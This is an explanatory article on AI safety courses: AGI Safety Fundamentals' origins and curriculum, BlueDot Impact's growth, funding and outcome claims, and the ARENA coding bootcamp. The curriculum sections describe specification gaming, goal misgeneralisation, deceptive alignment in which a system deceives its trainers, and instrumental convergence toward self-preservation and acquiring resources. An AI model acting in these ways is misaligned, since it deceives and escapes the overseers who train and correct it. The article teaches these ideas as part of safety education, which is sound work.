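# AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot Impact and ARENA: courses for entering AI safety work

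## Why was the AGI Safety Fundamentals course created, and what did it teach?

AI alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI governance means the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Two kinds of course have become standard ways into these fields. One is a discussion course that began in 2021 as AGI Safety Fundamentals, in which participants read set texts each week and discuss them in small groups. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. The other is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a full-time programming bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks.

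The discussion course, now run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact, has a wider intake than ARENA, which is for people who can already write code. The graduates BlueDot Impact (2024) quoted after one run included a machine learning engineer, a software engineer and someone about to start a master's degree in AI ethics.

### The Cambridge reading group

In 2020, people who wanted to learn about alignment were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. Jamie Bernardi, who ran a reading group on AI safety papers in Cambridge and later helped run the course, has described problems with both. The forum was not organized for beginners, who could not tell important posts from half-finished ideas or know what to read first, so each reader had to piece together their own picture of the field. Conversations took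 up researchers' time with basic concepts, and they suited confident people who did not mind looking foolish in front of an expert.

Some guidance did exist. One reader of Bernardi's account replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had all published reading guides by 2017. Another reader answered that a list of textbooks is a poor way to start.

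Bernardi's group, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, met to discuss a paper or a blog post. The group had not decided whether members needed to know any machine learning. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas and learned little.

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, of the local effective altruism group (part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduced Ngo as a former research engineer at DeepMind who had since moved to OpenAI. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world tried the curriculum between January and March 2021, five in a group with Ngo and five with the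 alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The pilot also prepared them to be facilitators, who lead a group through the week's readings without lecturing.

Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and Erwan opened the next run to anyone who could join online. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received about 260. Lockdowns may explain part of the high number. Bernardi attributes it to the effective altruism movement, which had told people for years that AI safety was a pressing problem without offering them much to do about it.

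An earlier project called RAISE had tried to meet the same demand and failed. Its team spent about two years writing an online course and closed when funders lost confidence. In November 2021 its founder attributed the projects' different outcomes to Ngo and Erwan's decision to use existing material, which let them concentrate on delivering it. Ngo said there had been no time to write much, and that the format came from reading programmes that effective altruism groups already ran at universities. The founder's explanation is probably incomplete, since several observers of RAISE had thought its team too inexperienced in alignment research to know what to teach.

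### The curriculum of late 2021

The version that Ngo published in late 2021, for January to March 2022, had an optional week on machine learning, seven weeks of reading and discussion, and a project. Participants met for an hour and a half each week in groups of four to six, matched by what they already knew. Before each meeting they did roughly two hours of reading and picked one of two exercises.

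Broadly, the first half of the course covered arguments that AGI could be dangerous, and the second half covered technical proposals for making it safe. The proposals are hard to appreciate without first learning the arguments. For example, it is hard to see the point of splitting a long task into pieces that a person can check before learning what happens when trainers reward work they cannot check.

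The optional week replaced the discussion with a lecture and live exercises. It covered neural networks, the optimisation methods used to train them, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding desired behaviour.

Week 1 covered what AGI would be and when it might arrive. In one reading, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton argued that, over the history of AI, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that rely on human design. Ngo concluded from this that people may build AGIs while knowing very little about how they think. In another reading, Holden Karnofsky summarized a long report forecasting that it would probably become feasible within four decades to train networks as large as the human brain to do highly consequential tasks, though the uncertainty was large.

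### Week 2: how a system could acquire the wrong goals

The second week had four core readings, which together took just under two hours, and each supplied a step in one argument.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the first, a 2020 article on specification gaming. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. For a complex task, it is hard to write a rule that captures everything the developer cares about, so the system may satisfy the rule without doing what the developer intended. Reynolds's facilitator notes on a later run, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, give the example of a simulated robot arm that was meant to grab a ball but instead placed itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grab it.

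The next reading was the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, and it brought in the distinction on which much of the course depends. Call whatever the training process optimises, such as the reward function, the base objective. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser and searches for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective the mesa-objective. There are then two gaps to close:

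- *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend.
- *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

The robot arm illustrates a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment can fail even when the reward function is exactly right. Ngo explains how this happens in notes to the 2022 version of the course. The reward function adjusts the system's behaviour during training, but the system does not refer to it while carrying out a task, such as playing a game. Training could therefore instil any motive that reliably led to high reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but they came to care directly about things that used to go along with it.

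*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a small example of this in a video game. The agent was meant to collect a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, which was nearly equivalent during training but not afterwards.

A wrong goal is a serious danger only in a system that pursues goals in a sustained way. In his first draft of the week, Ngo assumed that an AGI would do so. A participant from the pilot objected, having realised only through the course that an AGI need not be goal-directed. Ngo then swapped in two sections of a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who explains what a worrying kind of goal-directedness would involve and why developers seem likely to build systems that have it.

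The last step came from a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on what is now called instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually be more likely to achieve that goal if it survives, keeps the goal unchanged, improves its own thinking and technology, and acquires resources. By this argument, an AGI could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

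Some of the steps have stronger support than others. Researchers have collected many examples of specification gaming, but the claim about goal-directedness was a forecast, and Ngo admitted that he was not wholly satisfied with any of the posts on the subject. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also raised the possibility that developers might find a way to prevent mesa-optimisers from arising, in which case the inner alignment problem, as the paper defined it, would not need solving.

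### From threat models to projects

Week 3 covered how misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* outlines two ways this could happen, one through outer misalignment and one through inner misalignment. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that AI progress could speed up dramatically, which would make either harder to prevent. Another section of Hubinger and colleagues' paper discusses deceptive alignment, where a misaligned system earns high reward in training by deceiving its trainers. The week ended with Christiano's overview of the research field, and each of the next two weeks covered one part of it.

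Week 4 covered learning from humans. In behavioural cloning, a system imitates what people do. In reward modelling, people judge the system's behaviour and their judgements determine its rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Ngo compares these methods in his notes to the 2022 version. Cloning gives a system the least incentive to misbehave, but it is the hardest to push beyond human ability. The human feedback in reward modelling can reward good solutions that nobody anticipated, but also manipulation. Inverse reinforcement learning might work even on tasks that people cannot evaluate, but only with an implausibly accurate model of how people are irrational.

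Week 5 covered tasks too complex for a person to judge as a whole. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification break such a task into parts that a person can evaluate. In debate, AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human picks the winner. According to Ngo, these methods had less evidence from existing problems behind them than those of week 4, but there were better reasons to expect that they would still work on an AGI, and no known technique had both advantages. From 2022, the groups played a toy version of debate in the session.

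Week 6 covered two attempts to change how people do AI research: interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical work on the relationship between an AI system and the world that contains it. Week 7 turned to governance, with Allan Dafoe's overview of the field, Jesse Clifton's analysis of how cooperation fails, and Bostrom's suggestion that inventing technologies is like drawing at random from a set in which some may prove catastrophic. People mainly interested in policy could take a separate governance track.

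Four weeks later participants presented a project of their choice, on which the organisers expected them to spend at least ten hours. They could, for example, reimplement a paper, summarise a line of research or probe a language model for unexpected behaviour. For many people the project would have been the only practical part, because Ngo did not set out to teach programming or machine learning skills and directed those who wanted them to other courses.

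### The summer 2021 run

An earlier draft of this curriculum had its first large trial in July and August 2021. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators. They ranked the participants by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career stage, then put people with similar rankings together in groups of about five. Each group met online for seven 90-minute sessions. Around 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the sessions.

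By mid-November 83 participants, just under half, had filled in a feedback form. On average, they had spent 4.8 hours a week on the course, including meetings, and rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.5 out of 10. 42% had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% had become less concerned, and 49% had not changed their minds. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course, which the organisers reported as a 10% rise.

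The organisers asked for both figures on the same form, after the course, because they suspected that applicants would overstate their interest to get a place. But people who have just spent two months on a subject may underestimate how keen they were at the start. Those who dropped out had little reason to fill in the form. There was also no comparison group, although the organisers could have asked the same question of the roughly 90 applicants they had turned away. The figures therefore show only that participants who cared enough to reply felt more drawn to the field than they remembered feeling before. The interest they reported having at the start was also high, so the course mostly taught people who already leaned towards such a career.

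Not every participant moved in the direction of the average. One, who had considered a career in AI safety for five years, concluded during the eight-week course that it was not the right choice, which was also a useful result. The organisers knew of other participants who had gone on to work at machine learning laboratories or had won scholarships, but they gave no count. Bernardi later conceded that nobody can tell which of the participants' later steps resulted from such a course, because people take it when the subject already interests them.

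### Two early objections

Not everyone in the field wanted the course to exist. Bernardi records two criticisms from the early days.

The first argument was that serious people could read the sources for themselves. Most of those already working on alignment had done so, and Bernardi grants that people willing to work through the material alone would plausibly make good researchers. Course graduates also had few places to go next. A sceptic of RAISE had similarly argued that the most valuable contributions would come from people who ask questions nobody has thought to ask, and that this is hard to teach.

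Bernardi replies mainly that designing one's own curriculum takes a long time, even for very able people, who have plenty of other uses for their hours. Without a course, they might also miss the most important ideas. A growing field needs many people in any case, and a public syllabus gives outsiders something specific to criticise. Some of the 2021 participants said the course had saved them time. One expected that they would otherwise have spent another year or two reading papers occasionally, and less well. Another would have read most of the texts eventually, but thought the course had brought the best of them forward by months or years. The organisers selected these comments, so they show only that some participants benefited. They don't address the sceptic's point about originality.

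The second criticism was that the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable at the time, but replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, AGI was in the news so often that one course could add little attention. However, an application form is weak evidence of motives, and a release in 2022 cannot justify a decision made in 2021. Bernardi admits that these replies did not satisfy everyone. Reynolds, by contrast, expected some participants to end up at large technology companies making AI more capable, and thought they should understand safety too.

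### Revisions

Ngo and the organisers kept changing the course, and the list of weeks shows where their emphasis moved.

| Week | Late 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning | Introduction to machine learning | Introduction to machine learning |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
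| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight |
| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Interpretability | Interpretability |
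| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers | Governance, or agent foundations |

In the 2022 version, Ngo reframed week 2's central distinction, replacing outer misalignment with reward misspecification and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralisation. The experiments of Langosco and colleagues replaced the introduction by Hubinger and colleagues, which moved to the optional readings. Many participants in 2021 had come away confused about mesa-optimisers and about inner and outer alignment, and the new terms are easier to understand. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as a system competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. Researchers can observe this behaviour without settling whether the network contains an optimiser.

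The word "competently" separates this from ordinary failure. Ngo's paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which the course added to its week 2 readings at the same time, explains why the difference matters. Suppose a system plans by using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions will make it blunder less in unfamiliar surroundings, but if the scoring model is biased, they will also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal. A standard improvement in machine learning could therefore make goal misgeneralisation worse.

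In October 2022, Ngo published a sequel, *Alignment 201 curriculum* (Ngo, 2022), which aimed to prepare people to follow current research discussions. It required the first course and courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning. It began with five weeks of common reading, followed by a choice of three specialised tracks (eliciting what a model knows but does not report, agent foundations, and the science of deep learning) and then a literature review or project proposal. Ngo warned that most people who meant to work on alignment should gain much more machine learning experience before reading the whole curriculum, because their own engineering or research projects should generally come first.

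By the 2023 run, the course belonged to BlueDot Impact, which the course's organisers had founded in August 2022. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) lists separate units for the two halves of the old week 2 and a new unit on adversarial techniques. Threat models and learning from humans no longer had their own weeks, though Reynolds covers human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning under week 2. Week 7 covered governance by default, but a group could choose agent foundations instead, as the group Reynolds facilitated did.

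The course reduced its coverage of agent foundations from half a week in 2021 to a third of a week in 2022, and dropped the topic in 2024. In 2022, Ngo noted that researchers disagreed about its relevance to systems based on deep learning. BlueDot Impact explained the 2024 decision by saying that eight part-time weeks could not cover everything and that the course had mostly followed empirical research on the kinds of system that exist today. It acknowledged that this focus had limits, because future systems may use different technology and the field still has no agreed definition of alignment. BlueDot Impact also dropped the optional machine learning week in 2024, because participants kept confusing it with their icebreaker session, and moved the essential parts into week 1.

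More of the old week 2 is still taught. MIT AI Alignment's spring 2026 reading group, described in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), still spends a week each on outer and inner alignment, and the core readings in MIT's *Week 2* still begin with the 2020 article on specification gaming.

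## How did BlueDot Impact turn the curriculum into a large programme, and who else teaches it?

Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran the early 2022 alignment course while working for EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group. Their team had also run a course on alternative proteins. They co-founded BlueDot Impact that August, and it said in its founding announcement that being a new organisation would let it focus only on courses.

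BlueDot aimed to get more people working, in an informed way, on some of the world's most pressing problems. Its founders believed that many people had useful skills but wanted help before they would risk changing careers. They expected people to be more likely to make the change after studying a field for some weeks with others in the same position. The courses were always meant to lead to jobs, although at first BlueDot offered little besides teaching.

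Running everything by hand kept the course small. BlueDot Impact later recalled that in 2022, two people spent two weeks evaluating applications and one person then spent three months on logistics. The organisers often didn't know who had attended, and they sent last-minute messages to people they knew to find facilitators. Software now does most of this work, and a course's logistics take about a fifth of one person's time. BlueDot also began employing Teaching Fellows, who work half-time or more, facilitate five to ten courses each and must lead a mock discussion before being hired. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the courses had 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024.

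### How a cohort works

A cohort is a small group that takes a course together on a fixed timetable. Applicants fill in an online form about their experience and plans. Those BlueDot accepts then enter the hours they are free, and a scheduling program groups people with similar levels of experience who are free at the same time, whatever their time zones. In BlueDot Impact's current *Technical AI Safety* course, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing for each unit, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion with a facilitator.

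Adam Jones, who worked on the courses at BlueDot, reviewed one run in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). Jones reported that 93% of the people who had confirmed a place reached their first meeting. BlueDot then received 1,052 requests to switch cohort, and staff had to handle 15% of them by hand. A new rule automatically removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug made it remove some of the wrong people, and Jones could see no clear improvement in attendance.

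Participants spend much of each session in breakout rooms. In one activity, they each research a different case beforehand and teach it to someone else. In another, they debate a statement with someone who disagrees.

The organisers prefer this to solitary reading because participants have a weekly deadline and people who expect them to meet it, a facilitator can correct misunderstandings, and the group may become a source of collaborators and job leads. Bernardi has put average completion at about 75%, against as little as 20% for courses on the online platform Coursera. The comparison overstates BlueDot's advantage, because BlueDot selects its participants, whereas anyone can enrol on a Coursera course on a whim.

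Interviews are more informative about what the discussion adds. Participants in the June 2024 alignment course told BlueDot Impact that they found they understood the material less well than they had thought when they had to explain it. One compared the readings to vocabulary lists, which are of little use until you try to speak the language. Another had already studied the old curriculum alone and regretted not starting with the facilitated course. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out to be interviewed, but none replied.

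The interviewers also tested what participants remembered. About eight weeks after the session on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, they asked them to explain the method. Most participants gave an accurate but vague account. Few could describe the steps by which the judgements change the model.

### Changes after March 2024

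In the March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot reshuffled the cohorts before the final projects so that people with similar topics could help each other. This confused participants and separated them from people they had been meeting for eight weeks. From June, BlueDot kept each cohort together to the end. It also published examples of good projects, which participants had asked for more than anything else, and planned templates to help them write up their work clearly.

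The June course added a session on three subjects that had been missing or out of place: robustness (a model's resistance to attempts to make it misbehave), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and AI control (ways of preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned).

BlueDot Impact reported that half of the June participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. It rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, up from 42%, though it had also changed how it recruited the judges. Attendance at the last reading session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because the extra session made the course a week longer. The changes probably helped, given how much submissions rose, but BlueDot made several at once, so it is hard to know which one mattered.

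BlueDot thought participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, but it rated its work on their skills as "okay, but not excellent". These skills were critical thinking, clear writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones, which hiring managers had told BlueDot were often missing.

### The governance track

The organisers added governance in summer 2021 because some participants wanted to concentrate on policy. They put together a short curriculum that replaced the last three weeks of the alignment course for those participants' cohorts.

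A full course followed in early 2022. *AI Governance Course*, the post announcing it, argued that no existing introduction combined breadth, depth, accountability, career information and room for large numbers of people. The course had eight weeks of readings and discussion and a four-week capstone project of the participant's choice.

This structure lasted for several years. The July to September 2023 run took about five hours a week and grouped people by their policy experience. BlueDot Impact (2023) announced this run along with the change of name from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. In the 2024 version, described in AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, the live session lasted two hours, up from an hour and a half. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* offered an adapted version over five consecutive days for people who preferred to finish in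 a week.

BlueDot Impact's current course, *Frontier AI Governance*, runs for fewer weeks but involves more work each week. It takes about 40 hours, divided into six units, each with four to five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems. In July 2026 the course still took 25 hours, and BlueDot Impact advised people to take its AGI Strategy course first. It now requires no earlier course, only some familiarity with what AI can do and the risks it poses.

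AI Safety Montréal, a Canadian group that teaches the same material, has published an outline of the September 2026 version in its *Frontier AI Governance course*.

| Unit | Subject | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where the frontier stands | How to read developers' reports, independent tests and trends in capability | Write a short briefing for a decision-maker |
| 2. Power, windows and dependencies | Which companies, governments and international bodies can act, and what each depends on | Map the actors |
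| 3. The proposal landscape | Competing strategies, including international agreements, controls on computing power and private auditing | Make the best case for a view you disagree with |
| 4. Governance under acceleration | Races and concentrated power if AI speeds up AI research | Test a proposal against fast progress |
| 5. Contested questions | Either models that anyone can download, or whether to slow development | Write a position and defend it |
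| 6. Finding your leverage | Fellowships, roles and the participant's own skills | Plan an action for the next 30 days and a path for six months |

In the exercises, participants do small pieces of policy work, whereas the 2021 exercises mostly involved reflecting on the readings. Of the 30 core texts that AI Safety Montréal lists, 15 date from 2026 and only three from before 2025. Such recent readings suit a field where a policy can become obsolete within months, but BlueDot has to keep rewriting the course, and participants will soon need to replace much of what they read. The unit on contested questions includes opposing views, such as Joe Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI development and Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would probably backfire.

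### What BlueDot offers in late 2026

The current courses date from a 2025 redesign. The staff became convinced that their courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. After more than 50 interviews with experts, BlueDot Impact (2025) adopted defence in depth, an idea from nuclear power and aviation that uses several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, another may hold. For AI, it named five layers: society should prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous capabilities, constrain what models can do, withstand attacks that get through, and adapt to the economic and social changes.

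This enlarged the audience. An alignment course is mainly for future researchers, but the five layers also need treaty negotiators, cybersecurity experts and economists.

BlueDot Impact says most people now start with AGI Strategy, an introduction open to all backgrounds, and then choose Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance or Biosecurity. Each course is free and takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Complete newcomers can first take a 90-minute course on their own.

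AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* outlines the five units of AGI Strategy. They cover the race to build AGI, the causes of AI progress, three kinds of catastrophe (loss of control, concentrated power and biological attack), rival plans for avoiding them, and what participants could do next. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from the third week of Ngo's curriculum, is still a core reading. The methods that took up most of the second half of Ngo's course have largely moved to Technical AI Safety, which covers alignment, mechanistic interpretability (working out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour), tests of models, AI control, and the supervision of systems on tasks people cannot easily judge.

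After its courses, BlueDot Impact offers an online project course, several kinds of grant, and in-person programmes for people who have decided to work on AI safety. Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 pay for a project or an event. Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 allow people to leave their jobs. Grants in the same range also support journalists, other media work, and new AI safety or biosecurity projects.

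### From teaching to placing and funding people

BlueDot now describes itself as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course". During its Technical AI Safety course, it looks for promising participants and introduces them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships. This makes the discussion group a kind of audition, which may help ambitious participants but could make others less willing to admit confusion. In the 2024 interviews, people said they had valued being able to get things wrong in front of their cohort.

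In 2025, BlueDot Impact advertised for specialists who would identify what was holding back their part of the field, recruit people who could help, train them and place them in roles. Later that year it launched the AGI Strategy course alongside a $1 million fund. The course attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier companies, and BlueDot invited a few of them to "incubator weeks" to start AI safety companies. By then it had paid out $130,000, for work on AI insurance and on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

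BlueDot's reason was that the field was too small. It estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and believed that preventing the worst outcomes would take 100,000 by 2030. If that is even roughly right, teaching people who then go back to their old jobs achieves little. But BlueDot did not explain how it arrived at 100,000. Organisations would also have to create nearly all of those jobs first, which may be why BlueDot became interested in founders.

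By November 2026, BlueDot Impact reported that it had trained over 10,000 people, raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. It had 20 staff, hoped to have 50 within a year, and had moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. In July it had reported training over 5,000 people and raising $35 million. The July figure for people trained was probably out of date, because BlueDot had already claimed about 5,000 in 2025 and the total is unlikely to have doubled in four months.

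### Who pays

BlueDot doesn't charge for its courses. It considered charging in 2024, but some of the strongest applicants said a fee would stop them, and Jones noticed that many of these were civil servants and students. Each place on the 2022 alignment course cost about £440 to provide, and each place on the 2024 governance course about £600.

Most of the traceable money came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. After some support in June 2022, it recommended £300,000 (about $389,000), and in August 2024 it recommended £3,867,018 (about $4.98 million) over two years. The largest grant came after that. Good Ventures, a foundation that acts on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists it at $25,649,888 over three years.

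These three grants total about $31 million. In late 2025 BlueDot said it had raised $34 million in all, so a single grantmaker seems to have directed about nine-tenths of that. BlueDot does not name the donors who later brought the total to $71 million.

### Do a quarter of graduates find "impactful roles"?

BlueDot Impact tells prospective applicants that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It publishes no definition of an impactful role and does not say which graduates it counted or how many it reached. The figure also has no comparison group.

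The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's statement that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, and BlueDot says the field has only a few thousand people. Both statements could be true if "graduates" are a much smaller group than people "trained", if many impactful roles are in biosecurity or other fields, or if the 25% applies only to recent courses, but applicants can't tell whether any of these is the case.

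The closest thing to a published method is a study of the 342 people to whom BlueDot's founders offered places on the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched their online profiles and sent them a survey, and concluded that 123 of them, just over a third, were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

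But 85 of those 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. If so, the course brought at most about 6% of the people it accepted into a field they would not otherwise have entered. BlueDot argued that the course had helped the 85 find good roles sooner, based on their own survey answers.

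Even the 6% depends on BlueDot's judgement of what people would have done otherwise. Someone with no plans in January 2022 might still have become interested after ChatGPT's release that November. As in 2021, the 108 rejected applicants could have served as a rough comparison group, although they were presumably weaker candidates.

One reader of the study raised a different objection, that BlueDot had equated working on AI safety with having an impact. The 25% claim has the same weakness, because a job title can show that someone entered the field but shows little about what they achieved there.

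### University and city groups

Anyone can teach the courses. In 2024 AI Safety Fundamentals invited friends, workplaces and student societies to run their own versions with the public curriculum, provided they followed its guidance. *Template Session Plans* (2024) gives outside facilitators the activities for each alignment session. BlueDot considered adapting its software for local groups, but the groups wanted too many different changes for a small team to support. Jones thought student groups could manage with a Google Doc and some online forms.

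AI Safety Montréal's governance course follows BlueDot's six units and assigns the same preparation at home, but its 12 participants meet in person for three hours, an hour longer than the online sessions, and may ask questions in French. The group tells applicants that the course is not an official BlueDot cohort. Smaller groups use the parts of the curriculum they need. *Intro to RLHF* (2024), one group's log, describes a meeting where members watched an animated video about a training failure at OpenAI and then went over BlueDot's third week of material together.

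University groups often run the material as an introductory reading group, sometimes called a fellowship. The spring 2026 version at MIT AI Alignment lasts eight weeks, and experienced teaching assistants lead small sections. It keeps more of Ngo's structure than BlueDot now does, and adds newer subjects such as AI control, legal liability and American export controls on China. The only work outside the weekly meetings is a self-paced introduction to machine learning.

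Reading during the session helps because students have coursework and exams, and a discussion goes badly when half the group hasn't done the reading. In BlueDot's 2024 interviews, one person disliked the activity where participants teach each other a case, partly because others in the cohort sometimes hadn't researched theirs deeply. If everyone reads in the room, they all have the same text fresh in mind for the discussion, and a teaching assistant can help as soon as someone is stuck.

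The main drawback of reading in the session is the time it takes. The core readings for the second week of Ngo's 2021 curriculum took just under two hours, which would use up an entire BlueDot discussion. A group that reads in the session must choose shorter texts, read extracts or talk less. Everyone also has to work at roughly the same speed. One BlueDot participant said that reading at their own pace enabled them to take the course with a disability, and others found that writing answers beforehand helped them work out what they thought.

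There seems to be no published comparison of the two formats. Reading during the session probably works better for students who are only curious and would otherwise not attend. Someone already considering a career in the field can expect to learn more from a course that also requires several hours of work at home each week.

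## What does ARENA teach, and what do its participants gain?

Ngo's curriculum left programming to other courses. In January 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, started the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which taught machine learning to people interested in alignment. ARENA descends from MLAB.

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure organised the first run together. They planned for about 20 participants and offered to pay all their expenses, and 28 people took part in the three-week course. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. Participants learned by writing many small pieces of code. Shlegeris preferred this to reading papers or trying to reproduce a whole paper at once, because people find out much sooner whether they have understood something.

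Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants, although about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work straight away. It ran MLAB again that August, with room for about 40 people, and has no plans for another run.

### How ARENA began

Callum McDougall founded ARENA and kept MLAB's emphasis on exercises. In their report on the second run, O'Rourke and McDougall also credit a deep learning curriculum by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. That run took place over six weeks in May and June 2023, in a London WeWork office that ARENA shared with MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, so that participants could see what AI safety research is like.

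McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) announced in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* that the third run would take place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by several safety organisations. ARENA has stayed there, and by autumn 2024, 80 to 100 people from safety organisations, universities and other programmes worked in the building.

ARENA has changed its subjects more than its method. In 2023 it taught a four-day chapter on training at scale, which means spreading the training of a network over many processors. Participants gave the chapter's structure a median of 5 out of 10, and those who had come to learn the subject wanted to build more from scratch instead of using ready-made libraries. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move the essential parts into other chapters. In 2024 ARENA added a week on LLM evaluations, which test what a large language model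 can do or tends to do, because it knew of no good teaching material on them.

### A day on the course

The working day runs from ten to six and starts with a lecture, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a former participant and teaching assistant. Participants spend most of the remaining time pair programming. Partners work through the exercises together and take turns writing the code, and this rotation makes long days of concentration bearable. If both get stuck, they can call a teaching assistant through Slack. Each evening participants fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with.

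Most exercises isolate one small idea and come with a solution and automatic tests. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, Leon Lang, who took the course in 2025, advises people who are stuck on an important exercise to work out which piece of information they are missing, look up only that in the solution, and then go back to the problem.

The first week is optional and covers neural network fundamentals. Participants write some of the operations used in image-recognition networks and build their own backpropagation, the method for working out how to change each number in a network to reduce its errors. Of the 27 people who started the summer 2026 run, 25 took part in the optional week.

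### Building a transformer from scratch

The next week begins with the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In one day, participants build a version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. They write it in parts:

1. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. It adds another vector that represents the token's position.
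2. An attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector.
3. A simpler network processes each vector separately.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, each time adding the result to the existing vector.
5. A final layer turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

Attention is the part Lang most wants people to write themselves. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To update a token, the program multiplies that token's query by the key of every token so far, including its own, and scales each result to get a score.

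Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The program raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It then adds the three value vectors in those proportions, so two-thirds of the new information comes from the token with the highest score.

The program must also give later tokens a weight of zero. If a participant forgets this, the network can use the token it is supposed to predict, so it will score very well in training and then fail to write new text. Someone who has only read about attention could easily miss this, but a test reveals it within seconds.

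The exercise prepares people for mechanistic interpretability, which takes up the rest of the week. Participants study the inner workings of trained models and reproduce results from well-known papers. In one case, they look for the attention components that lead a model to answer "Mary" when it has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In 2025 Lang counted nine days of material for the five-day week, and in 2026 some participants got only about halfway through what ARENA had intended.

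### Reinforcement learning, evaluations and projects

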